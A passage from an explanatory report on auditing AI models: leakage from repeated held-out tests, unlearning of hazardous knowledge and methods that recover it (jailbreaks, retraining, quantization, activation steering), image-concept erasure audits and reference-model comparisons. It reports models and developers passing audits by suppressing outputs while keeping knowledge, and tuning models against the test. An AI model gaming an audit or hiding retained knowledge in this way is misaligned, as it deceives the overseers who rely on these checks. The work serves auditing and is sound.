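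Refitting can also lead an auditor to fail a model that has improved. After training, one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a dessert recipe. A new probe rated the response as harmless on average, but still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe had partly learned to detect a topic, so an auditor who treated every high score as a sign of the trait would have failed the model.

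### How repeated audits leak the test

Held-out probes become less effective with repeated use, even if they stay secret, because a developer can use each result to prepare the next submission. Statisticians have studied the same problem in data analysis, where researchers repeatedly check their conclusions against the same holdout set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who reuses a holdout set. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 variables each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the examples were for training and half were the holdout set. The simulated analyst selected 500 variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set,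 which was no longer a fair test because the analyst had used it to choose the variables.

In a representation audit, the error would be in the opposite direction. The developer would keep whichever changes lowered the probe's accuracy on the auditor's statements, so that accuracy would understate how well the probe does on new statements.

The auditor can bound this error. Suppose the auditor has *n* test statements and the developer has received *k* answers, each either "pass" or "fail". Let the true accuracy be the accuracy the same probe would have on an unlimited supply of similar statements. If the model was chosen without any knowledge of the test, the probability that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

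Three pass/fail answers can come in 2³ = 8 different orders, and *k* answers in 2ᵏ. Since the developer's next submission can depend on the test only through these answers, there are at most 2ᵏ models they might submit. The chance that the measurement is badly wrong for any of them is at most 2ᵏ times the chance for one. Setting this product equal to *d*, the risk of error that the auditor accepts, and solving for *t* gives

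t = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

With 1,000 test statements and *d* = 0.05, the margin is about 0.05 after one answer, 0.07 after ten and 0.19 after a hundred. If the measured accuracy is 51%, the true accuracy could therefore be as high as 56% after one answer and 70% after a hundred. To keep the margin at 0.05, the auditor needs about 139 more test statements for each additional answer, which comes to about 14,600 statements for a hundred answers.

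Exact scores leak information faster than pass/fail verdicts. A score out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values and so carries about as much information as ten verdicts, so ten exact scores widen the margin as much as a hundred verdicts. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. With nearly exact scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The paper proposes announcing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best, which makes the error grow far more slowly with the number of submissions.

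Rare answers also reduce the margin needed. If the auditor stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail", so the developer has only one possible history at each attempt, and a hundred attempts involve at most 100 different models rather than 2¹⁰⁰. The same calculation then gives a margin of about 0.06 instead of 0.19. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version for tests in which one of the two answers is rare.

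These are worst-case limits, and ordinary use may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting to the 3,600 examples used for the public leaderboard. But Kaggle based the final ranking on a separate hidden set, so the teams had little to gain from tuning to the public one. A developer who must pass an audit to release a model has a stronger motive to tune to it.

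The formula covers only sampling error, the gap between the probe's accuracy on the auditor's statements and its accuracy on all similar statements. It does not protect against a probe that reads the wrong layer or belongs to a family that cannot read the information. After ten failures, a developer may find a kind of change that defeats the auditor's probe on every statement of that type but leaves the knowledge in the model. The measured accuracy would then be correct, so adding test statements would not prevent the false pass.

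### Conditions for keeping the test secret

The developer has to freeze the submission before the auditor draws the examples and fits the probes. The auditor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and later compare it with the released model's fingerprint. The AILuminate benchmark, which tests how AI systems respond to hazardous prompts, has a similar rule. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects a system's end-to-end workflow makes it a different system for the purposes of the test. Under such a rule, a developer who adjusts a model after it passes a representation audit would have to submit it again.

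Each new submission should count towards a fixed limit on attempts. The limit has to apply to the claim rather than to the model, or the developer could reset the count by renaming the model. The limit can't cover tests the developer runs privately with its own probes, which is another reason to write new examples instead of taking them from public sources.

Coarse feedback is harder on honest developers. If the auditor wrongly fails a clean model and says only "fail", the developer has no way to find the mistake. One solution is for the auditor to explain the result in full only when it is about to retire the test set. The developer then learns which statements the probe classified and at which layers, and can challenge the result, but cannot use those statements to prepare for the next test. The developer can still learn how the auditor tends to work, so the auditor should also vary the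 layers and probe families.

Auditors also need to retire test sets, because using them exposes them to the developer. If the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can record every statement the auditor enters, unless protected hardware hides the inputs. AILuminate uses public prompts for transparency and private ones for official results. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes a system for refreshing the prompts regularly, which needs a broad group of contributors and strict quality checks to produce prompts varied enough to resist overfitting. An audit of dangerous virology knowledge would need specialists to write and check thousands of new statements, so replacing the test set could easily cost more than running the probe.

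Finally, the auditor must not also sell the developer help. A single remark from a consultant, such as a suggestion to look again at the middle layers, can reveal more about the test's design than many pass/fail answers, and a limit on attempts would not restrict such remarks. A commenter on Nanda's essay raised a related concern about Goodfire, an interpretability company. They believed it planned to charge leading AI developers for help using model internals in training, and objected that interpretability tools should serve as a held-out test of alignment. Another participant, who had talked to the company, doubted that this was its main plan. Regardless of Goodfire's plans, a firm that taught a developer to train against its probes could not later use them as a secret test of that developer's models.

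## Trying to recover unlearned knowledge by prompting and retraining

An auditor can try to recover the knowledge by prompting or retraining the model instead of fitting a probe. If the model then answers questions it supposedly no longer could, and the auditor has not supplied the answers, the developer did not remove the knowledge. Much of the research on such tests concerns hazardous science and starts with a benchmark and an unlearning method published together in 2024.

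### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version had 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives question counts that add up to about 3,700. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous but safe enough to publish. To check that they were a fair substitute for dangerous ones, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

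The paper also introduced an unlearning method. An early version calls it CUT, while later papers credit the same work with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which also disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on other text. CUT trains the model to minimise

L = ‖h(x₁) − (h₀(x₁) + c·v)‖² + α‖h(x₂) − h₀(x₂)‖²

Here x₁ is hazardous text and x₂ is harmless text. The activations at one chosen layer are h in the model being trained and h₀ in the original. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text along a direction v, which runs from the model's representation of being an expert on a topic to its representation of being a novice. The constant c sets the size of the push. The second term holds the activations for harmless text in place, and α balances the two terms. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

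On Zephyr-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% overall, but it fell sharply on the parts covering virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues then looked for hidden knowledge. Linear probes trained to pick the right answer did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make a larger model, Yi-34B, answer one biosecurity and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. They concluded that CUT did more than hide the information superficially.

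That conclusion did not hold up for RMU. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, yet other researchers had obtained the knowledge from such models with hand-written prompts. An auditor who trusted the probes would have wrongly passed these models. RMU trains the model to change its activations, which are what a probe measures, and may leave most of the network's weights unchanged.

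### Varying the prompts

Behavioural elicitation means prompting for the same knowledge in many different ways. If a model reliably outputs a specific fact, that is strong evidence that it holds the fact or can work it out. Failure to elicit the fact is much weaker evidence that it has been removed, because nobody can try every prompt.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich had measured success by "familiarity", a score GPT-4 gave to the model's continuations of Harry Potter text. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still did worse than the original. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a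 model's training, produced modest gains. Putting the opening lines of the first book in the prompt also helped.

Changing the measure made far more difference. When Lynch and colleagues asked short trivia questions instead, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original, and on two-choice questions it was only a little worse. They suspected that the familiarity measure particularly favoured this unlearning method, since a high score requires text full of Harry Potter terms, which the method trains the model to avoid. Linear probes found the answers to easy questions as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. Probes therefore exposed the leftover knowledge here but missed it in RMU models, and an auditor can't know in advance whether they will expose it in a given model.

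An auditor who tries many prompts also needs a rule for combining the results. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports the highest accuracy that any jailbreak in a varied set achieves, for each of five unlearning methods, including RMU. This makes sense because a malicious user needs only one prompt that works, but taking the highest score also inflates the result by chance. If a model guesses on 100 four-choice questions, a single attempt scores 25% on average, but the best of 20 independent attempts averages about 33%. With 1,270 questions, roughly the size of the WMDP biology set, the best of 20 averages only about 27%.

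Counting a question as recovered if the model answers it correctly under any prompt would be much worse. With ten independent random guesses per four-option question, a model would "recover" 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, of the answers on average. The auditor can correct for both effects by using the same prompts and scoring on a model that never had the knowledge.

The auditor can learn more if the developer also provides the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model invented records for 400 people, including their postcodes, and then tried five unlearning methods on some of them. After one of these methods, the model typically answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. But the training had pushed the correct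 letters and digits to the bottom of the model's ranking, where a model that had never seen the records would not be expected to put them. This made the characters easy to identify, and Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes from the rankings.

### Retraining and the control it needs

To test relearning, Lynch and colleagues briefly trained the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the whole series by length. Its familiarity score rose almost to the level of the original Llama 2. But the sentences were full of Harry Potter content, so a model never trained on the books might have improved as well.

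If the retraining data contain the answers, the evidence is how quickly the model recovers them. If an unlearned model reaches 60% accuracy after 20 training steps, while a similar model that never knew the material needs 400, the unlearned model very likely kept some of the knowledge. If the other model needs only 25 steps, both may have learned the answers from the new data. Deeb and Roger regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with these tests. Some developers also use methods designed to slow retraining, which could make a model appear to have lost knowledge it still has.

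Deeb and Roger's own test keeps the answers out of the training data. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights and *U* the unlearning process. The process has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the answer been different, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining.

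The target facts are chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, then divided at random into a training set and a test set. The developer makes the model unlearn both sets. The auditor then retrains the model on the training set and tests it on the test set. If the model's answers to the test questions improve, the retraining must have undone whatever was hiding those facts, because it didn't teach them.

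Deeb and Roger applied this to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with RMU or one of two other methods, using dates of historical events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Each experiment used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. For every method, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after both had the same retraining, provided that unlearning had reduced its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. With the historical dates, much of the knowledge came back even after RMU was applied strongly enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

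Deeb and Roger's control used invented birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on the test set after retraining on the others, so the retraining revealed little about the test birthdays. Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays and then unlearned them. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery ratio was below 35%. Since the original model cannot score above 100%, these unlearned models must have scored below 35%, close to the control. An unlearned model can therefore pass the test. But the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, and they warn that such facts may be easier to remove than those a model learned in its main training.

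A small example shows how an auditor can use the control. Suppose there are 800 facts for retraining and 200 four-choice test questions on other facts:

| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 80% |
| Unlearned model A | 27% | 70% |
| Unlearned model B | 26% | 35% |
| Never trained on the facts | 25% | 33% |

Subtracting the score of the control, which never knew the facts, gives recovery ratios of (70 − 33) / (80 − 33), or 79%, for A and (35 − 33) / (80 − 33), or 4%, for B. With 200 questions, the two-point difference between B and the control is well within sampling error. Simply dividing by the original's 80% gives 88% for A and 44% for B, which makes B seem to have kept almost half of the knowledge, but the control would get 41% on the same measure. If the test set overlapped with the retraining set, the control might score 65%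 instead of 33%, and A's 70% would be weak evidence that it had kept anything.

Other researchers have kept the answers out of the retraining data in different ways. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tests whether a model can produce a keyword that never appears in that data. Recovery became harder the further unlearning had moved the model from the original. More retraining did not always help, and on one data set success fell after 40 steps, so an auditor should try several durations. Łucki and colleagues retrained on just a few unrelated examples. According to *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), this almost completely undid the unlearning. When the data have nothing to do with the subject, the model is unlikely to have learned the answers from them.

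### Why knowledge returns so quickly

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in their output, but they could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt. The models' internal representations of the rules began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

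The time needed to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The time needed to lose the representation was proportional to 1/η². If a developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth to protect the model's other abilities, suppression takes 10 times as long, but losing the representation takes 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained a bilingual model further on only one of its languages. This suggests that a developer who stops as soon as the behaviour disappears from the outputs will often stop before the representation is lost, although none of this was deliberate unlearning, which might target representations more directly.

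Some newer unlearning methods resist retraining for longer. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) restricts unlearning to changes that barely affect the model's activations on related harmless questions. A model unlearned with a standard method regained half of its lost capability within 30 retraining steps, whereas models unlearned with the new method resisted retraining for all 100 steps of the test.

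But the method sometimes removed little knowledge. One version lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1% on Google's Gemma and from 38.4% to 31.5% on IBM's Granite. These drops were about 12% of Gemma's margin over guessing and 51% of Granite's. An auditor should therefore check how much knowledge was left before retraining as well as how much came back.

A model that resists retraining may still contain the unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts would then not expose the others. They tried to approximate this case by training a model to hide particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, but they are unsure whether the result carries over to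 more natural cases. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), standard relearning tests recovered little from image classifiers, but the classifiers' activations still grouped images of the forgotten class together, and a test designed to use those groups succeeded.

The method also suits facts better than skills. An auditor can hold back the date of one event while training on the dates of others, but it is hard to divide the ability to program into parts so that training on one does not help with the rest.

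### Compressing the model or changing its activations

Retraining is one form of model tampering, in which an auditor alters a model's weights or activations to see what it can still do. Quantization is another form that takes much less compute. It stores each weight with fewer digits, and developers routinely use it to make models smaller and faster. Unlearning methods are usually designed to keep the weights close to the original, to protect the model's other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) explains that rounding can then erase the difference between the original and unlearned weights.

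Suppose an original weight is 0.231 and unlearning changes it to 0.224. If the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1, both become 0.2 and the change is lost. A change to 0.26 would survive, because it rounds to 0.3. If enough weights lose their changes, the compressed model behaves much like the original. A developer who submits the full-precision model to the auditor and releases a compressed one could therefore cause a false pass by accident.

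How much quantization recovers depends on what the developer removed. Hu and colleagues found that it recovered little of the private information they had invented. After one unlearning method, however, the token rankings still revealed almost all of the postcodes, so an auditor who had tried only quantization would have passed that model.

Łucki and colleagues altered the model's activations as it ran, without changing its weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that this raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Because this involved no retraining, the model could not have learned the answers during the test. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning methods of the time mostly hid knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

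### Three audits of image generators

The same problems arise with image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt, until an image appears. Developers who want the model to stop drawing something, such as nudity or an artist's style, can edit its weights or steer it away during generation. Auditors have mostly checked whether this works by prompting the model. Three papers from late 2026 examine the image-making process.

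Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures how hard an image model must be pushed to draw the forbidden concept. In theory, the smallest total push that makes the concept certain to appear, summed over the steps of generation, equals −log *P(E)*, where *P(E)* is the probability that the model draws the concept without being pushed. A concept that needs only a small push is still close to the model's normal behaviour. Zhu searches for the smallest push that makes two separate image-recognition systems detect the concept, and calls the result a barrier.

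To test the measure, Zhu generated 1,500 images with each model and used detectors that had played no part in the audit to count appearances of the concept. In all 18 comparisons between two erasure methods applied to the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. Eleven of these comparisons were fairly easy because they involved a method that only steers generation and leaves the weights unchanged. The measure was also right in the other seven.

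The steering method had a barrier near zero for nudity. Nudity leaked into 14.1% of its images on a standard set of prompts but 85.5% on explicit ones, close to the original model's 88.2%. An auditor who used only the standard prompts would have missed most of this leakage.

The estimated barrier is useful only for ranking methods. The best method for removing nudity still leaked it in 1.4% of images, which corresponds to a −log P(E) of about 4.3, but its estimated barrier was 224.5. The estimates tend to be too high because the search finds a push that works but may miss a smaller one. In some cases, giving the search 2.5 times as much compute cut the estimates by about 40%, though the ranking stayed the same. A low barrier therefore shows that the concept is easy to revive, but a high one may only mean that the search missed a smaller push.

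In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to restore the erased concept through the model's activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They find features that respond to the concept in the original model but less so after erasure, and add the original values back while the edited model generates an image. As a control, they add the same values to randomly chosen features.

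This restored the concept in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as restored if the result beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points. The total uses the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene, which succeeded in 22 and 37 combinations separately. Earlier test results had also influenced the design, and Shi and colleagues call these runs exploratory. When they fixed the procedure in advance and retested one combination, a detector found cats in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with none for the control and 76% for the same combination in the exploratory runs.

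Even a clear success would be ambiguous, because the added values come from the original model and carry information about cats, so they can produce a cat even when the prompt doesn't mention one. The auditor may be supplying the concept instead of uncovering it, just as retraining on data that contain the answers may teach the model those answers. Comparing against random features doesn't rule this out, since they carry no information about cats. Shi and colleagues accept that the amount of information left in the model is unknown.

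### When training and audit share a measure

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same audit as its main evaluation and as a signal in its unlearning procedure. The original model generates an image of the concept, the auditor partly obscures the image with noise, and the edited model completes it without a prompt. If a classifier confidently recognises the concept in the result, the edited model has probably kept it.

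One method was used to remove ten kinds of object from SDXL, a widely used image generator. The classifier's average confidence was then 0.18, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for the other methods that could be scored. The low score alone is weak evidence of removal, because the method was trained to lower it. The results are stronger evidence against the other methods, which their developers had not designed around this audit.

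Better evidence comes from measurements that the training did not use. When the model was given ordinary prompts, a separate classifier recognised the forbidden objects in 8% of its images, compared with 64% for the next-best method that left the model usable. Three published prompt attacks succeeded 14.5% to 17.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% to 80.4% against the strongest competitor. Deng and colleagues used these attacks only for evaluation, but their training method also looks for and blocks alternative text inputs that could revive the concept, so it partly overlaps with the attacks. They did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method or try to restore the objects by retraining, which would have been the most informative check.

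Zhu used the audit's findings to repair a model that still produced nudity, then checked the result with a detector that had played no part in the repair. The leak fell from 16.2% of images to none in 1,500, and the separate detector recorded a fall from 21.8% to about 0.1%. The barrier also rose from near zero to 245, but this was less informative because the repair had used directions from the same search. When a developer has used an audit's findings to repair a model, the auditor should give most weight to a held-out detector that found the concept in the original model.

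### What the auditor needs

To elicit unlearned knowledge by prompting, the auditor needs the model's outputs without any filters the company has added to its product. Otherwise, a blocked answer may come from the filter rather than the model. The auditor also needs a query limit high enough to try many prompts and, ideally, the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Hu and colleagues needed these probabilities to read the rankings.

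To run a relearning test, an auditor needs the right to train a copy of the model, which the developer can grant by handing over the weights or offering a training service. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) notes that relearning is harder for outsiders who can only send queries, particularly if the provider restricts retraining or monitors what they send, so the auditor needs an exemption from such limits. The auditor also needs the original model, a comparable model that never saw the material, and enough detail about what the developer removed to write two independent sets of questions. The developer should not see the test questions in advance.

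Retraining takes more compute than prompting. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates on each of two splits of the facts, or 12 training runs per model. Covering the original, unlearned and control models takes 36 runs. If the auditor searches less thoroughly on the unlearned model than on the other two, the comparison will favour the developer.

Quantization takes much less compute, but the auditor must test every compressed version that the developer plans to release. Zhu's image audit requires the edited model's weights, and Shi and colleagues' image audit also requires the original model's weights.

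If retraining restores dangerous knowledge, the auditor is left with a dangerousRecovered model. The agreement with the developer should state where the auditor may keep that copy, who may use it and when they must delete it. It should also state which of the developer's claims the auditor is testing. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can retrain them, so recovery by retraining is a direct safety problem. If users can only send prompts to a filtered service, the same result disproves a claim that the knowledge is gone, but it doesn't show that a user could recover it.

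## Comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the data

Several tests in the last section relied on a control that had never learned the material. The whole audit can use such a control as its standard. The control is then a reference model, trained in the same way as the developer's model but without the data in question, and the unlearned model passes if it behaves like the reference.

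An unlearned model can meet this standard and still contain information that was in the deleted data. If a newspaper asks a developer to delete an article, a model trained without the article may still have learned the story from other papers. The predictor that Mazhar and Galhotra retrained without the smoking column would also count as a perfect reference, although smoking still influenced its predictions. According to *Position* (2026), an ability that the unlearned model has and the reference lacks is a sign of leftover influence, but an ability that the reference has should survive unlearning. A model can therefore also fail by forgetting too much, as happened when one unlearning method pushed the postcodes to the bottom of a model's rankings.

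### Testing the pass mark on the reference

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used reference models to check the audit as well as the unlearning. They took nine open language models with at most 1.7 billion weights and trained each on eight invented facts, mixed with ordinary text. Each model then had to forget four of the facts and keep the other four. If there were no facts to keep, a developer could pass by going back to the model from before this training. They made each reference model by repeating the training without the four facts to be forgotten. Using five random seeds per model gave them 45 cases, for which they produced 820 unlearned candidates by several methods.

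They measured knowledge by loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Each additional nat of loss divides that probability by about 2.7.

Researchers often compare an unlearned model with its reference on the same wordings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung call this the trained-probe criterion, although its "probes" are test prompts rather than classifiers fitted to activations. When they reworded the prompts, the unlearned models that met this criterion still assigned much higher probability to the forgotten facts than to facts they had never learned. The average gap was 2.82 nats, or about a 17-fold difference in probability. The criterion had favoured models that suppressed particular sentences but kept the knowledge.

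Yang and Yeung also tried a stricter certificate with fixed limits. A candidate had to pass a screen for leftover knowledge and have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it was meant to keep. It also had to pass a "round trip", in which they retaught it the forgotten facts and checked that it ended up within 0.5 nats of the original model. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all the conditions, which looks like a very poor result for unlearning methods.

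But the reference models met them in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the model from before unlearning, which had been trained on the facts to keep, was within the limit for those facts in only 4 cases, because its median loss on them was 1.20 nats. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cases, mostly because the extra training made it drift. Since even models with no hidden knowledge almost never passed, the low pass rate was weak evidence about the methods.

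The screen performed much better. For each forgotten fact, it measures the difference between the candidate's loss and that of the base model, which never learned the fact. It does the same for 16 invented facts that no model has learned, and rejects the candidate if its loss relative to the base model is significantly lower on the forgotten facts than on the invented ones. All the prompts use wordings held out from training and unlearning. On a sealed set of wordings that Yang and Yeung used only once, the screen rejected the model from before unlearning in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

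An earlier version of the screen could not have rejected any candidate because it used too few facts. It ranked the losses on 4 forgotten facts against those on 4 unlearned ones. There are 70 ways to choose which 4 of 8 facts rank lowest, so even the most extreme result has a 1 in 70 probability of occurring by chance. Because the screen tested up to 20 candidates at once, rejecting one at the usual 5% level required a result rarer than 1 in 400. With 16 unlearned facts, the most extreme result has a probability of 1 in 4,845, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. An auditor using the smaller set could have reported that no model showed significant leftover knowledge, regardless of what the models had retained.

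Passing the screen is still weak evidence of removal. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed handled the forgotten facts the same way as facts they had never learned, with any difference no larger than the variation between retrained models.

Training is partly random, so even two references trained on the same data differ. Yang and Yeung retrained one reference per model family three times. In each family, 90% of the differences on individual facts were below a threshold, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families. They used these thresholds as tolerances in a new certificate, which compared each candidate's forgetting with the reference and its damage with what the model could achieve before unlearning. It certified 38 candidates in 15 of the 45 cases, and the other 30 cases were "uncertified".

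The number of certified candidates depends heavily on the tolerance. The Qwen family, whose retrained models varied most, supplied 29 of the 38. Applying the smallest tolerance to every family left only 4 candidates, in 4 cases. An auditor who adopts this rule should therefore cap the tolerance, or a developer whose training is hard to reproduce will face an easier test.

In the 15 cases with a certificate, the chosen candidate was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on reworded forgotten facts, compared with 5.17 for the candidate chosen using the usual trained-probe criterion. The 0.80 is low partly because the certificate selects for closeness on this measure. That selection does not explain the 5.17, which is a serious problem for the trained-probe criterion.

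Yang and Yeung also found that suppressing answers without removing the knowledge defeated the whole battery of output-based tests in 12 of the 45 cases. They therefore limit their certificate to models whose developers did not prepare for it, which an auditor can rarely assume.

The screen also cannot handle facts that a model can guess. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a model retrained without the deleted authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on their answers, because the style of the other answers made these much easier to predict. On matched new questions that no model had learned, the loss was about 8 nats. A candidate that forgot properly could not come close to that loss, and the screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. "Uncertified" was the right verdict, because the comparison facts did not show what forgetting would look like.

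### Checking the comparison before judging the model

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, built this kind of check into the audit's sequence of steps. They studied a developer that adapts an existing language model to its own records and later has to delete some of them. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on 1,000 records, then applied unlearning to 200 of them.

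Membership inference uses a model's loss on a record to guess whether the record was in the training data. Auditors often use it to compare deleted records with records that were never in the training data, and they take an AUROC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. This makes sense only if a model trained on neither group would have similar losses on both.

The reference gate tests this assumption first. Gulati and Wunder retrained each model without the 200 records and used the comparison to judge unlearning methods only if this reference model's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55. On abstracts of scientific papers, the reference scored 0.47 for both models. On books, it scored 0.12 and 0.26. An AUROC far below 0.5 separates two groups as clearly as one far above it, so an auditor who skipped the gate would have failed the reference even though it was adapted without the deleted books.

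The two groups of books came from different sources. When Gulati and Wunder instead compared the deleted books with unused ones from the same source, the score for one model rose from 0.257 to 0.523. This supports their explanation but does not settle it, because they made the change after seeing the failure and did not try it on the other model.

They then measured how much a model's loss on the 200 records changes when nothing is deleted. On their scale, 0 is the model's loss on those records before deletion and 1 is the reference model's loss.

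| Control | Deletes the records? | Paper abstracts | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new random seed | No | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Routine update on 200 new records | No | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Retraining without the records | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retraining, then the routine update | Yes | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Ordinary maintenance can apparently produce a small shift that looks like forgetting. It can also shift the reference model, so the auditor should compare models that have had the same updates.

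If the comparison passes the gate, an unlearned model has to pass four checks:

- **Membership:** its AUROC lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
- **Targeted shift:** its loss on the deleted records moves at least half as far as retraining would move it, while its loss on the kept records moves by at most a fifth of that distance.
- **Utility:** its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by no more than 10% on either kept records or unseen ones.
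- **Valid run:** the training did not break down numerically.

The same model must pass all four checks. At four of the seven strengths tested for one method, the average membership score was in the range that counts as forgetting, but perplexity on the kept records had risen at least 12-fold. The score reached that range because the model could barely predict any text. Averages over several runs can also mislead. At another strength, the average of three runs met the limits for targeted shift and utility, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership check.

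On the abstracts, the retrained Llama model passed all four checks in all three runs, but no tested configuration of three unlearning methods did. The thresholds are engineering choices and the models are small, so this result does not show that the methods fail in general.

### What each level of access adds

Gulati and Wunder distinguish three levels of access. With the released model alone, an auditor can measure its outputs or losses. With checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after the deletion, the auditor can measure how much each record's loss changed. White-box access adds the weights and the gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a record more likely.

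Access to the second checkpoint helped more than access to gradients in identifying which records the developer had deleted. The change in loss between checkpoints worked about as well as the best gradient-based method, with an AUROC above 0.99 for both, and took less compute. Using the released model alone gave worse results.

Even so, a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms when deletions are rare. Suppose a detector catches 98% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With one deleted record for every 100 others, about half of its flags are wrong. Gulati and Wunder project that 37% to 79% of the flags from their two best detectors would be right at this ratio. The same comparison could reveal who asked for deletion, so the auditor has to keep the earlier checkpoint and the results confidential.

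Wider access can also uncover real deletions that a narrow test misses. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models to test whether auditors could detect known deletions. For 7.8% of the deleted examples, auditors could detect the deletion only by examining a wider set of activations than the 36 dimensions that fed the model's final predictions. Other deletions remained undetected even with the wider set. Luo, Yin and colleagues also show how a partial deletion can pass as complete. If a user asks for records 1 and 2 to be deleted, an auditor might calibrate a test only on models that lack both records or neither. A test that responds only to record 1 will appear perfect during calibration, but it will then pass a model that has lost record 1 and still holds record 2.

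Comparing two checkpoints is much less informative if the developer trains the model to do well on the comparison. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose that developers show users how much less probability the new model assigns to their deleted text than the old one did. If an unlearning method leaves this gap too small, their method trains the model directly to widen it. They present this as a way to build evidence of deletion into a model, but the gap is then mainly evidence that the training widened it. Their system also still uses the original model to draft answers and filters out drafts that resemble the deleted text, so an auditor would have to conclude that the data had not left the system.

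### Certified unlearning and its lower bounds

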